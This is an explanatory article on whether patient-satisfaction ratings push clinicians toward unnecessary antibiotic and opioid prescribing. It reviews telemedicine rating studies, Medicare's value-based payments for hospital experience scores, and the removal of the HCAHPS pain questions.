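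Suppose 100 doctors have average ratings spread evenly between 4.7 and 4.9 stars, so that each 0.002 of a star is worth one place. Suppose also that 90.9% of patients give five stars if they get an antibiotic and 72.5% if they get nothing, and that everyone else gives four. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics at half of visits will average 4.817 stars. If the same doctor starts prescribing at three quarters of visits, the average goes up to 4.863. The gain is less than a twentieth of a star, but it moves the doctor up 23 places. (This treats the whole association as an effect of the prescription, so it is an upper estimate.)

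### A service that trained its clinicians

Included Health, another US telemedicine company, trains its clinicians in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain to patients why they don't need them. The training includes a webinar with role-played examples of these conversations. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers adults who saw these clinicians for bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold. The researchers, several of whom work for the company, expected the training to weaken the link between antibiotics and ratings.

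| | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rated visits | 8,437 | 47,695 |
| Period | 2013–2016 | 2021–2022 |
| Visits with an antibiotic | 66% | 14.8% |
| Five stars, antibiotic | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| Five stars, other drug | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Five stars, no prescription | 72.5% | 92.4% |
| Gap between antibiotic and no prescription | 18.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Odds ratio for the same comparison | 3.23 (2.67 to 3.91) | 2.56 (2.03 to 3.23) |

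The gap is less than a third as large at Included Health, which trained its clinicians, but much of the reduction is because nearly everyone there gave five stars. In the earlier study, 27.5% of patients without a prescription gave fewer than five stars, compared with 9.1% of those with an antibiotic. At Included Health the figures were 7.6% and 2.3%, so the ratio was about three to one in both cases. The odds ratios, which partly account for this ceiling, differ by no more than chance could plausibly produce.

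There was also no untrained comparison group. The two studies cover different companies and years, and by 2021 a broader range of people were using telemedicine. Kambam and colleagues included only two diagnoses, for which antibiotics are never the right treatment, and their patients may have been less likely to expect a prescription. Because of this restriction, a visit drops out of the data if the clinician gives in to an insistent patient and records the illness as sinusitis. If that happened often, the remaining patients would be those easiest to satisfy without an antibiotic.

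The visit lengths don't quite fit the idea that careful explanation closed the gap. Visits without a prescription averaged 8.4 minutes, about a minute less than visits with one, though arranging the prescription could account for some of the difference. Longer visits got slightly better ratings, but an extra minute improved ratings by about the same amount whether or not the patient got a drug.

The study gives good reason to think that clinicians can prescribe few antibiotics and still please most patients. Prescribing rates in the study were nearly 75% lower for upper respiratory infections, and 50% lower for bronchitis, than published rates for telemedicine. Of the patients who left with no prescription, 92.4% still gave five stars. But a company that ranked these clinicians against each other by their ratings would still give them a reason to prescribe.

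### Where refusing costs little

In other settings the penalty for refusing is small, or applies only to some patients. *Low-Value Antibiotic Prescribing and Clinical Factors Influencing Patient Satisfaction* (Sharp et al., 2017) examined 5,169 visits for sinusitis at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, excluding the complicated cases most likely to need antibiotics. Patients gave favourable scores after 79.5% of visits with an antibiotic and 75.4% of visits without one. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval (1.00 to 1.55) that barely excludes no difference. Seeing their regular doctor was more strongly associated with favourable scores, with an odds ratio of 2.06.

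If the 4.1-point gap were entirely due to the antibiotics, a Kaiser doctor would have to write about 24 unnecessary prescriptions to gain one favourable score. On the service that Martinez and colleagues studied, five or six would be enough to gain one five-star rating. The gap may be smaller at Kaiser because patients who know their doctor are more willing to accept a refusal, but Sharp and colleagues found no clear antibiotic effect whether patients saw their own doctor or someone else. Only 18% of the patients surveyed responded.

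Coenen and colleagues asked patients separately whether they had expected, hoped for or requested antibiotics. Overall, 92.6% were satisfied with the consultation. Going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among the 41% who had hoped for them, whose odds of being satisfied were 0.39 times as high (interval 0.17 to 0.90). Only 123 patients said they were not satisfied, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect in the others. Still, we would expect this pattern if satisfaction depends on patients getting what they want, because those who never wanted an antibiotic have no reason to mark the doctor down for not prescribing one.

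Experiments are better evidence that the prescription itself affects satisfaction, because the researchers decide who gets it. Several have tested delayed prescribing, where patients get a prescription to use only if they don't improve, or have to come back for it. *Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* pooled data on 55,682 patients from nine randomised trials and four observational studies. Symptoms a few days later were equally severe whether antibiotics were delayed or immediate.

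The results for satisfaction are mixed. Sax describes a study in which patients who got antibiotics immediately were more likely to be very satisfied, even though their illness took the same course. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists two British studies in which satisfaction was lower with delayed prescribing, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. A Spanish study found no significant difference between delayed and immediate prescriptions, and in a New Zealand study patients with delayed prescriptions were slightly more satisfied, though this could be due to chance. These studies suggest that withholding antibiotics lowers satisfaction in some settings, but probably by less than the telemedicine figures imply. A delayed prescription is also a milder test than a refusal, since the patient still gets something.

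There is less experimental evidence on whether better communication can make up for a refusal. The same review found only one study of patient education that measured satisfaction. Patients who received booklets were slightly less satisfied, but the difference was not significant. *Education vs Clinician Feedback on Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections* (Du Yan, Dean and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in telemedicine. Both groups of clinicians received training and one also received individual feedback, so the trial can't isolate the effect of training.

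The observational evidence is more encouraging. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports on a study of children's telemedicine visits, in which paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors but had 1.5 times the odds of a five-star rating. Longer visits received higher ratings only when the doctor prescribed no antibiotic, which would fit with parents valuing the explanation. Kambam and colleagues looked for the same pattern in adults and didn't find it.

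### Do doctors prescribe for the ratings?

The studies above establish that ratings have weak validity for this one decision, because patients tend to give higher ratings when doctors prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily. That could be true without ratings influencing doctors at all. Degradation would require doctors to prescribe more because someone rewards high ratings, and there is much less evidence for that.

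Kambam and colleagues cite surveys in which clinicians named fear of a bad rating as one reason for overprescribing, though the surveys don't measure how many prescriptions result from that fear. Doctors can also give in to patients for reasons unrelated to ratings. In a survey of British general practitioners by the organisers of the Longitude Prize, a science prize, 44% admitted having prescribed antibiotics to get a patient to leave the room.

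Doctors seem to respond to what they think patients want. In the cough study, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 12 times as high when the clinician believed the patient wanted one. Clinicians recorded the belief and the prescription on the same form, so some may have reported the belief afterwards to justify the prescription. But patients answered the satisfaction question in a research diary, so the clinicians had no rating to gain by prescribing.

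The doctors also often misjudged what their patients wanted. They recognised only about half of the patients who hoped for antibiotics, and a third of the patients they thought wanted antibiotics had not hoped for them. Of the 123 patients who weren't satisfied, the doctors believed 108 were. A doctor who prescribes to please patients will therefore often give antibiotics to people who would have been content without them.

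Comparisons between services can't show whether satisfaction scores lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics either. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) found that children were less likely to get antibiotics when they saw their usual practice by telemedicine than when they used a commercial service. According to CIDRAP's *Direct-to-consumer telemedicine tied to more antibiotic prescribing*, the researchers suggested that commercial doctors may care more about satisfaction scores. But those doctors also don't know the families, can't easily follow up and may have less training in treating children, any of which might make them prescribe more.

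Doctors may also prescribe antibiotics to save time, a motive that would exist even if nobody collected ratings. In a second analysis of the telemedicine data, Martinez and her colleagues found that visits were about 20 seconds shorter when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, KETR reports.

Ratings could also increase prescribing without changing any doctor's behaviour, because many telemedicine patients choose their own doctor and can see the ratings. Suppose one doctor prescribes antibiotics at 80% of visits and another at 40%. If they see equal numbers of patients, the overall rate is 60%. If the first doctor's better rating attracts three quarters of the patients, the overall rate rises to 70%.

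Martinez's team has proposed leaving visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' overall ratings. A telemedicine company could test how much ratings influence prescribing by making this change for a randomly chosen half of its doctors and checking whether they then prescribe fewer antibiotics than the rest.

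## Paying hospitals by patient-experience scores

Medicare began paying for experience scores under Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) on a known date and left some hospitals out, so researchers can check whether the money changed anything. That comparison was not possible in the antibiotic studies. What researchers can learn from it depends on the reward pressure, meaning how much money is tied to a metric and whether the money changes that metric. The pressure in HVBP was low. Experience scores rose over the years, but they rose about as fast in hospitals that Medicare didn't pay for them.

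### From survey answers to dollars

CMS withholds the same percentage of the basic payment for every Medicare inpatient at about 3,000 hospitals. The cut started at 1% in October 2012, rose by a quarter of a point each fiscal year, and has been 2% since fiscal 2017. CMS then returns all the money to the hospitals but gives more to those that score well, so penalties for some hospitals fund bonuses for others.

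Norton, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, explain how CMS worked out each hospital's share in fiscal 2015:

1. For each of eight experience measures, such as communication with nurses or the overall rating, CMS takes the percentage of patients who gave the best answer. For most measures this is "always", and for the overall rating it is 9 or 10 out of 10.
2. The hospital gets up to 10 achievement points per measure. It gets none if it is below the median hospital, 10 if it matches the average of the top tenth, and something in between otherwise.
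3. It can instead get up to 9 improvement points for beating its own earlier score. CMS counts whichever number is higher, so a poor hospital can still earn something by getting better.
4. It gets up to 20 consistency points, depending on its weakest measure. A hospital above the median on all eight gets the full 20.
5. These add up to an experience score out of 100, which made up 30% of the hospital's total score. Clinical processes, outcomes such as deaths, and Medicare spending made up the rest.
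6. CMS converts the total score into a percentage and applies it to the hospital's Medicare payments about two years after the patients' stays.

### What an extra point is worth

In fiscal 2015, CMS withheld 1.5% of these payments, which would have been $300,000 for a hospital due $20 million. Each point of total score returned 2.58% of the money withheld, or $7,740 for this hospital. With a total score of 40, it would have got back $309,600, which is $9,600 more than CMS withheld.

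One more point on one experience measure adds 0.3 to the total score and so brings in $2,322. To earn that point the hospital has to please more patients. Say the median hospital has 70% of patients giving a 9 or 10 and the top tenth average 85%. A hospital between the two then needs another 1.5 percentage points for each achievement point, which makes one percentage point worth about $1,550. If it raised all eight measures by one percentage point, and the others were spaced in the same way, it would gain about $12,400, or 0.06% of its $20 million. Shared among 500 doctors and nurses, that is $25 each. (The sums leave out consistency points and rounding.)

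An individual doctor can do little to earn the hospital even this much. If 70% of a hospital's patients give it a 9 or 10, a doctor who treats 1% of them would raise that share only to 70.3%, even by getting a 9 or 10 from every one. CMS would pay the hospital about $460 for that increase.

A typical hospital had little money at stake in any one patient-experience score. Norton and colleagues calculated what each hospital would gain by moving up a tenth of the national ranking on a single measure. The median gain was under $5,000 for the patient-experience measures, compared with around $20,000 for the Medicare spending measure. For the overall rating, 149 of 2,937 hospitals would have gained nothing, mostly because they were already near the top.

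Bonuses and penalties for all the measures combined were also small. According to GAO's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2015), an evaluation by the US Congress's auditors, the median bonus in fiscal 2015 was $39,000 and the median penalty was $56,000. About three quarters of hospitals gained or lost less than 0.5% of the affected payments.

### The programme and the survey in 2026

CMS still withholds 2% of payment, and patient experience counts for a quarter of the total score. The share of payment that depends on it has therefore grown from 0.3% in fiscal 2013 (30% of 1%) to 0.5%.

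For patients discharged from January 2025 onward, the questionnaire grew from the 29 questions described in *Impact of Early Admission Surveys on Physicians' Communication Skills* to 32, with new items on care coordination, rest and information about symptoms. CMS also changed the questions on how quickly staff respond and dropped a set about the transition to care at home. Hospitals' old and new scores on these subjects aren't comparable, which is a problem for a formula that rewards improvement.

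To deal with this, CMS adopted a rule in 2024 that scores hospitals for fiscal 2027 to 2029 only on the six measures that stayed the same: communication with nurses, communication with doctors, communication about medicines, discharge information, cleanliness and quietness, and the overall rating. Each counts for about a third more during those years because there are six measures instead of eight. The revised measures enter the payment formula in fiscal 2030.

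### What happened to the scores

GAO plotted the median hospital's patient-experience scores from 2008 to 2014. Most rose steadily before payments began in October 2012 and kept rising at about the same rate afterwards. GAO also interviewed 20 officials at eight hospitals, who said HVBP had reinforced their existing quality work and helped justify hiring more staff for it, but hadn't changed its direction. The eight hospitals weren't a representative sample, and the trend analysis had no comparison group.

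Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*, followed 3,452 hospitals from 2008 to 2014, 3,033 of them in Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) programme and 419 outside it. Across all the hospitals, the share of patients giving a rating of 9 or 10 rose from 64.3% to 70.9%. (The Commonwealth Fund, which supported the research, gives the increase as 6.1 points rather than 6.6.) Most of the gain came before 2011, which the researchers treat as the programme's start.

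In the HVBP hospitals, the yearly gain fell from 1.51 percentage points before 2011 to 0.56 after it, a slowdown of 0.95. In the other hospitals, it fell from 1.28 to 0.47, a slowdown of 0.81. The difference between the slowdowns, called a difference-in-differences estimate, is meant to exclude whatever was affecting all hospitals at the time. By this estimate, the HVBP hospitals improved by 0.14 points a year less than expected, with a 95% interval from 0.56 less to 0.30 more. Payment may therefore have had no effect, and even at the favourable end of the interval it added less than one percentage point over three years.

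Medicare's payments depend on patients' overall rating of a hospital, but not on whether they would recommend it. If hospitals had focused on the questions that affect payment, the overall rating should have improved faster than the recommendation score. Improvement slowed on both measures, and the HVBP hospitals didn't differ significantly from the rest on either. The HVBP hospitals that started with the worst ratings improved by about 10 points over the whole period, but mostly before 2011, and some of that improvement was probably recovery from an unusually bad first year.

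The study's weak point is its comparison group. Of the 419 hospitals in it, 379 were critical access hospitals, which are typically tiny and rural, and the other 40 were in Maryland, which had its own payment incentives for quality. Papanicolas and colleagues got the same result when they compared only hospitals of similar size, ownership and location, though this left fewer hospitals to compare.

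Improvement slowed when the financial incentives began, perhaps because hospitals had already made the easy changes when CMS began to publish their scores or when they saw HVBP coming. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association made a similar argument about a later study, which covered the first four years and also found no benefit for patient experience. AONL, an association of nurse leaders, quotes her as saying the result "should not be surprising" because the measures had been public for years. Papanicolas and colleagues are less sure that hospitals had no room left to improve, since many scored well above the national average.

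### The exception of pain

Liu, Gauri and Jindal (2022), in *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals' Medicare Reimbursements*, reached a slightly different conclusion: pain management was the only measure that improved in response to the payments, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* They combined several years of data from six sources, used propensity score matching to pair hospitals that had a similar estimated chance of being in the programme given their characteristics, and then made a difference-in-differences comparison.

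Pain is a plausible exception, because staff can respond to a complaint of pain at once, with a drug or more attention, while a noisy ward or poor communication takes longer to fix. But a single positive result among several measures may be a fluke, and Papanicolas and colleagues found no significant difference in pain management. A better pain score also can't show how the hospital achieved it. Medicare has since removed the pain questions from the payment formula, which Liu and colleagues warn may weaken the programme's effect on satisfaction.

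### Hospitals with more to gain

The hospitals with the most to gain could have responded even if the average response was zero. Norton and colleagues tested this in 2,972 hospitals. For each measure, they calculated how many points a hospital would add to its total score by moving up a tenth of the ranking, then checked whether hospitals that could gain more points improved more over the following year.

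They did on four of the eight experience measures. For each extra point of total score on offer, the share of patients giving a 9 or 10 rose by another 0.66 percentage points (standard error 0.19). The average hospital had only half a point on offer, so its share rose about a third of a percentage point more than that of a hospital with nothing to gain. That difference is near the upper end of Papanicolas and colleagues' interval, so the two studies' results are compatible.

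After accounting for what hospitals stood to gain on the other measures, Norton and colleagues found a response on five of the eight. The largest was 0.98 percentage points, for pain management, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' finding. Communication with nurses, staff responsiveness, and cleanliness and quietness showed no response.

Some of this may be chance. The hospitals with nothing to gain on the overall rating were mostly small ones with very high ratings, and small hospitals' scores fluctuate more because fewer patients answer the survey. A hospital with a top score one year has probably had some luck, and its score will tend to fall the next. The other hospitals would then seem to be responding to the money even if HVBP had no effect on them. Norton and colleagues adjusted for hospitals' size, ownership and overall bonus, among other things, but not for their starting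 scores on the measure.

Hospitals also receive their official results long after the patients have gone home. Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in a follow-up also called *Moneyball in Medicare*, note that hospitals whose results barely change from year to year can guess their current performance. Using data on about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018, they found that even small incentives were associated with improvement. But they tested only Medicare spending and survival after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Akosa Antwi (2022), in *How Hospitals Respond to Value-based Payment*, cautions that the results may not extend to other measures.

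### What the small effect rules out

Pursuing a higher patient-experience score can harm patients only if hospital staff change what they do to raise it. On most measures, staff either changed little or made changes that didn't raise the score, so HVBP probably did little harm this way. Pain is a possible exception, and trying to please patients can hurt them even when the score doesn't rise.

The data on patients' health don't suggest harm either. AONL reports that deaths from pneumonia fell more in HVBP hospitals than in others during the first four years, while deaths from heart attacks and heart failure showed no such difference. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*, which covers 14 states from 2007 to 2016, found no consistent improvement from Medicare's three hospital pay schemes combined. Neither finding isolates the effect of the experience payments,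 because CMS was also paying for lower death rates and other results at the time.

This is reassuring about HVBP, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a large reward depends on approval. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor could switch tasks freely, so even a tiny reward was enough to make him switch. Retraining a hospital's staff is expensive, and a hospital may not do it for a few thousand dollars.

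GAO's evaluation contrasts HVBP with a separate Medicare programme that penalises hospitals only for readmissions. Readmission rates were flat until the end of 2009 and began to fall around 2010, the year Congress passed the law creating the penalties. GAO notes that other factors may have contributed, but suggests that the single target and larger penalties may help explain why readmission rates changed when the HVBP measures didn't.

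### Pay for individual clinicians

Critics of satisfaction scores can reply that the pressure comes from employers who tie a doctor's own pay to ratings, not from HVBP. If a doctor earns $250,000 and 5% depends on patient ratings, $12,500 is at stake, about what the whole hospital in the earlier example would gain by raising all eight measures by a percentage point. The doctor also has far more control over the result.

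It is harder to establish how common such pay is, or what it does. In 2015, *Using Patient‐Reported Information to Improve Clinical Practice* described financial incentives based on patients' reports about individual clinicians as "nascent" in the United States, but increasing. Its examples include a contract introduced in 2007 by the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which set targets for both clinical quality and patient experience, and a Medicare scheme that was to adjust payments to large physician groups first and to all physicians by 2017. These examples show that the practice was spreading, but not that it raised anyone's ratings or that patients got worse care because of it.

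The hospital studies give only indirect evidence about individual bonuses. If many HVBP hospitals had responded with large individual bonuses, and the bonuses had worked, their scores should have improved more than those of the comparison hospitals. They didn't, so either few hospitals introduced such bonuses or the bonuses had little effect on the hospital's overall score. But these comparisons would not detect the effect of a bonus scheme that was already running before 2011, because it would have influenced scores both before and after HVBP began.

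## Pain questions and opioid prescribing: a suspected harm and a changed survey

Pain management was the only experience measure that Liu, Gauri and Jindal found to have improved in response to Medicare's payments. Critics of the survey worried that hospitals might raise their pain scores by giving patients more opioids, addictive painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. CMS removed the pain questions from the payment formula because of this concern, though it said it had no evidence for it, and later dropped them from the survey. Research has since found at most a weak association between opioid prescribing and pain scores. It is still unclear whether the questions led doctors to prescribe more, because almost every hospital started using them at about the same time.

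### The questions and the accusation

The old HCAHPS survey asked patients whether they had needed medicine for pain. Those who said yes reported, on a scale from never to always, how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain".

In April 2016 a campaign group, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, asked CMS to remove the questions. Its statement, which Gregory quotes in *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*, blames them for "encouraging aggressive opioid use" in hospital and after discharge. Spelled out, the accusation has four steps:

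1. Payment and publication make hospitals care more about their pain scores.
2. Hospital managers press doctors and nurses to raise the scores.
3. Doctors prescribe more opioids in the belief that this will work.
4. Some of the patients who get these extra opioids become dependent or overdose, or their pills end up with other people.

Doctors could prescribe more for this reason even if the belief in step 3 is false. Most of the research is about whether hospitals that prescribe more opioids get better scores, not whether the survey changed what doctors did.

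### How much pressure doctors were under

The pain questions had little effect on hospital payments. Under the 2015 formula, a hospital due $20 million from Medicare would have gained about $23,000 by going from no points to full marks on pain. In July 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent agency, conceded that the questions had "a very limited connection" to payment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score*. But the department added that many clinicians reported feeling pressure to overprescribe.

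Interviews confirm that some clinicians felt this way. Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues interviewed 23 doctors and nurses at six hospitals in one Midwestern health system for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* (2020). Nearly all thought hospitals contributed to the epidemic, and several blamed Medicare's payment rule. One doctor seemed to think that a hospital "does not get paid" if it controls pain badly, which greatly overstates the penalty. A nurse described staff giving in, "for the sake of patient satisfaction scores", to a patient who kept coming back to the emergency room.

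The clinicians had volunteered for the study, and the interviewers began by asking whether hospitals were contributing to the opioid epidemic, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views. The interviews also don't show how many prescriptions resulted from the payment rule. The clinicians named several other causes, including standard orders that gave every knee-replacement patient the same opioid. A metric unrelated to approval also distorted care when one doctor gave patients a 30-day supply so that they wouldn't return within the month and count as readmissions.

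Pressure to treat pain also came from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. It introduced pain standards in 2001 because hospitals often failed to assess or treat pain, according to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*. Pain became known as the "fifth vital sign", and nurses had to assess it alongside blood pressure and temperature. A doctor who felt pushed to eliminate pain in 2015 may have been responding to these standards, the survey or the patient.

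Medicare first paid for experience scores in October 2012, too late to explain most of the opioid epidemic. According to *Assessment of Opioid Prescribing Practices* (Meisenberg, Grover and colleagues, 2018), retail opioid prescribing in the United States began to climb in the early 1990s, grew by 300% and peaked in 2012. Publication of the scores, which began in 2008, could have contributed to the last few years of the rise, and the payments could have slowed the later decline, but neither could have started the increase.

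The claim that extra prescriptions do harm has better support. Meisenberg and colleagues cite studies linking a clinician's prescribing habits to the chance that patients become long-term opioid users. Surgeons also often prescribe more than patients need. In one study mentioned by AJMC, a health-care publication, surgical patients took only 28% of the pills they were given, leaving the rest for other people to potentially take.

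### Hospitals that prescribe more

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2017) tested whether hospitals that prescribe opioids more generously get better pain scores. They used insurance and pharmacy claims for more than 31,000 surgical patients, according to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation. The operations took place between 2012 and 2014 and ranged from orthopaedic to heart surgery, Healthcare Finance News reports.

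The researchers calculated the average amount of opioids that each hospital's patients collected in the 30 days after discharge, then divided the 47 hospitals, all in Michigan, into fifths. AJMC reports that patients in the lowest-prescribing fifth collected, on average, the equivalent of fewer than about 47 standard oxycodone tablets, and 69.5% said their pain was always well controlled. In the highest-prescribing fifth, patients collected the equivalent of more than about 62 tablets on average, and 69.1% said their pain was always well controlled. The difference in reported pain control was not significant before or after adjusting for patients' illnesses and earlier opioid use.

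This result is useful for a surgeon who worries that smaller prescriptions will hurt the hospital's score, but the survey asked about pain during the hospital stay, while the prescriptions were for the weeks at home. Lee and colleagues chose that period because patients often fill in the survey while they are still taking the pills, so a generous prescription might improve their memory of the stay. The prescription data also covered only surgical patients with one private insurer, while the hospitals' scores came from all kinds of adult inpatients.

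A national study did find an association. *Hospital Prescribing of Opioids to Medicare Beneficiaries* (Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic, 2016) examined 623,957 hospital stays in 2011 by patients who had not collected an opioid in the previous 60 days. After 14.9% of these stays, the patient collected one within a week of discharge. Among the 77,092 such stays with later records, 42.5% were followed by another opioid claim more than 90 days after discharge. Some of these patients presumably had illnesses that continued to cause pain, so the 42.5% is not an addiction rate.

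The researchers then compared 2,512 hospitals. New opioid use was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals at the 75th percentile for the share of patients whose pain was always well controlled than at hospitals at the 25th, or about one more patient in every 112. Across the middle half of hospitals, new opioid use ranged from 12.3% to 17.4%, so the difference is about a sixth of that range. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation is roughly 0.17, and pain scores would account for only about 3% of the variance in prescribing.

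The Michigan study could easily have missed an association this weak. If the true correlation is 0.17, a study of 47 hospitals has only about a one in five chance of getting a statistically significant result. The studies also measured prescribing differently. Lee and colleagues measured the amount of opioids prescribed, while Jena and colleagues counted the patients who started taking them. The two results don't contradict each other, and together they suggest that any association is small.

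The national association also does not show that hospitals were overprescribing to earn better scores. Its data come from the year before the payments began, although the scores were already public. Opioids are also the right treatment for some patients, unlike antibiotics for a cold, and a hospital that takes pain seriously might control it better and also prescribe more opioids.

Comparing individual patients is also difficult because those in the most pain tend to get the most opioids. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge from surgery* covers 4,273 patients in 25 countries. Those who went home with opioids spent a median of 20% of the following week in severe pain, compared with 10% for those without, and the gap remained after the researchers matched similar patients. The opioids are unlikely to have caused all this pain, and the matching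 probably missed some of the reasons doctors prescribed them.

Both groups gave their pain treatment a median rating of 90 out of 100. This suggests that opioids didn't increase satisfaction, provided the groups started with similar pain. If the opioid group was in more pain to begin with, its patients might have been less satisfied without the drugs, and a benefit could exist despite the equal ratings.

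### Hospitals that cut back

A better test is to reduce prescribing and see what happens to the ratings. Meisenberg and colleagues did this at a Maryland health system with more than 44,000 patient visits a month. Starting in October 2016, doctors got training and could see how their prescribing compared with other doctors'. Patients got leaflets about the risks of opioids, and the system ran a campaign in the local media.

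By April 2018, the amount of opioids prescribed per visit had fallen by 58%. In the emergency department it fell by 49%, while the share of patients who rated their pain management 9 or 10 out of 10 rose from 52% to 61%. Return visits for pain did not increase. There was no comparison group, so something else may have improved the ratings, and the education campaign may have persuaded patients to expect fewer opioids. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that the department needed its old level of prescribing to keep patients satisfied.

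The doctors had worried about this, and the campaign's leaders reassured them with data showing that satisfaction after surgery did not depend on the amount prescribed. Maryland's hospitals are outside HVBP, so Medicare's formula did not create the threat, although the state has its own quality incentives.

*Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for keyhole hip surgery at a New York hospital. A new policy in October 2018 cut the average prescription from the equivalent of 33 oxycodone tablets to 14.5. Patients rated their pain control 4.78 out of 5 before the change and 4.76 after it. But only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery under the new policy, and the 95% interval for their average rating runs from 4.58 to 4.94. A drop of a tenth of a point would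 fit these data, and could be enough to affect a ranking.

*Evaluation of Interventions to Reduce Opioid Prescribing for Patients Discharged From the Emergency Department*, a systematic review, found only four studies that measured satisfaction. Two reported no effect, one had a response rate of 1.9%, and one reported a rise from 52% to 61%, the same figures as in Maryland. None of the studies in the review reported how much pain relief patients got. Patients may stay satisfied because they didn't need the extra pills, or because they put up with more pain when a doctor explains why they are getting fewer. A satisfaction score can't distinguish between these explanations.

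### A change that reaches every hospital

Even a perfect comparison of hospitals could not show how the pain questions affected prescribing nationally. Suppose three hospitals give opioids to 10%, 15% and 20% of their patients, and all score 70 on pain. CMS then introduces the pain questions. Managers get nervous, and each hospital starts giving opioids to another 3% of its patients. If opioids have no effect on the scores, the hospitals now prescribe to 13%, 18% and 23% and still score 70.

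A researcher who compares the hospitals will find no association between prescribing and scores, and will correctly conclude that prescribing more doesn't raise the score. But the questions have still led every hospital to put 3 more patients in every 100 on opioids. The comparison misses this increase because it looks only at differences between hospitals.

Conversely, a correlation between opioid prescribing and pain scores would not show that the survey led doctors to prescribe more. If opioids do improve pain scores, hospitals that prescribe more will score higher even if the survey has no influence on their doctors.

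To measure how the pain questions affected prescribing, researchers need to compare how prescribing changed when the questions or the payments were introduced or removed, both at hospitals affected by the change and at hospitals that weren't. Small rural hospitals outside HVBP could serve as a comparison for the payments, though with the same weaknesses that Papanicolas and colleagues ran into. They would be less useful for testing the effect of publishing scores, since many of them publish scores too.

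### How CMS changed the survey

The groups that complained to CMS in 2016 wanted different things. The American Hospital Association (2016) asked CMS in April to suspend the use of the pain questions in the payment formula, but agreed that the survey should keep asking about pain and CMS should keep publishing the scores. The American Society of Anesthesiologists was concerned that publishing the scores might itself be contributing to opioid use (*CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey*, 2016).

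CMS proposed the hospitals' version on 6 July and adopted it on 1 November. In its press release, CMS (2016) wrote that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing, but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel. In an accompanying fact sheet, it attributed the decision to "an abundance of caution" and said it knew of no studies supporting an association between pain scores and opioid prescribing. The claim about studies was not quite right, because Jena and colleagues had published their modest association that summer, but it was still fair to say that nobody had shown an effect.

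The rule removed the pain questions from payment calculations starting in fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017. The questions stayed on the survey, and CMS kept publishing the results while it developed replacements.

CMS tested the new questions on patients from 51 hospitals (*Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure for the HCAHPS*, 2017). The two questions it chose ask how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and about how to treat it. A hospital can score well on both without prescribing anything. With 300 completed surveys per hospital, about 10 to 12% of the variation between hospitals' scores on the new questions was noise, compared with 29% for the old question on how often pain was well controlled. Hospitals that scored well on the old questions also tended to score well on the new ones (correlations of 0.51 to 0.62).

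CMS assessed whether the new questions gave consistent answers, distinguished between hospitals and predicted patients' overall ratings. These are good statistical properties, but concern about opioid prescribing prompted the change, and CMS did not test whether the new questions would lead to less of it than the old ones.

The same tests suggest that removing the pain questions from the payment formula left some of the incentive in place. Patients' overall rating of the hospital still affected payment, and of the pain questions studied, the two old ones were most strongly associated with that rating. A manager who believed that opioids made patients happier would still have had a reason to want more of them prescribed.

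The new questions replaced the old ones for patients discharged from January 2018. In October 2018 Congress passed the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, a law on the opioid crisis. From 2020, the law allowed survey questions about communication about pain only if they took account of whether staff had told patients about the risks of opioids and the alternatives to them. CMS had tested a question on whether staff explained the side effects of pain medicine, but left it out because the answers didn't correlate well with those to the other two questions. CMS dropped the pain questions for patients discharged from October 2019, and today's survey has none.

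### Did prescribing fall when the questions went?

CMS's removal of the questions from the formula offered a chance to test the accusation, but a simple before-and-after comparison is nearly useless. Opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012 and would almost certainly have kept falling after November 2016 even if CMS had left the survey alone. In 2016, New York limited first prescriptions for acute pain to a week's supply, and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. The federal government declared a public health emergency in 2017, and hospitals like the one in Maryland were running their own campaigns.

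It is also unclear which date should separate "before" from "after". Payments in fiscal 2018 depended on patients treated in 2016, most of whom had already been discharged when CMS adopted the rule. Doctors could have felt less pressure when they heard the proposal in July 2016, when the payments changed in October 2017, or when the old questions disappeared in January 2018. Some may never have heard about the changes. Most of Mazurenko's interviews took place after the payments had changed, and clinicians still blamed the payment rule.

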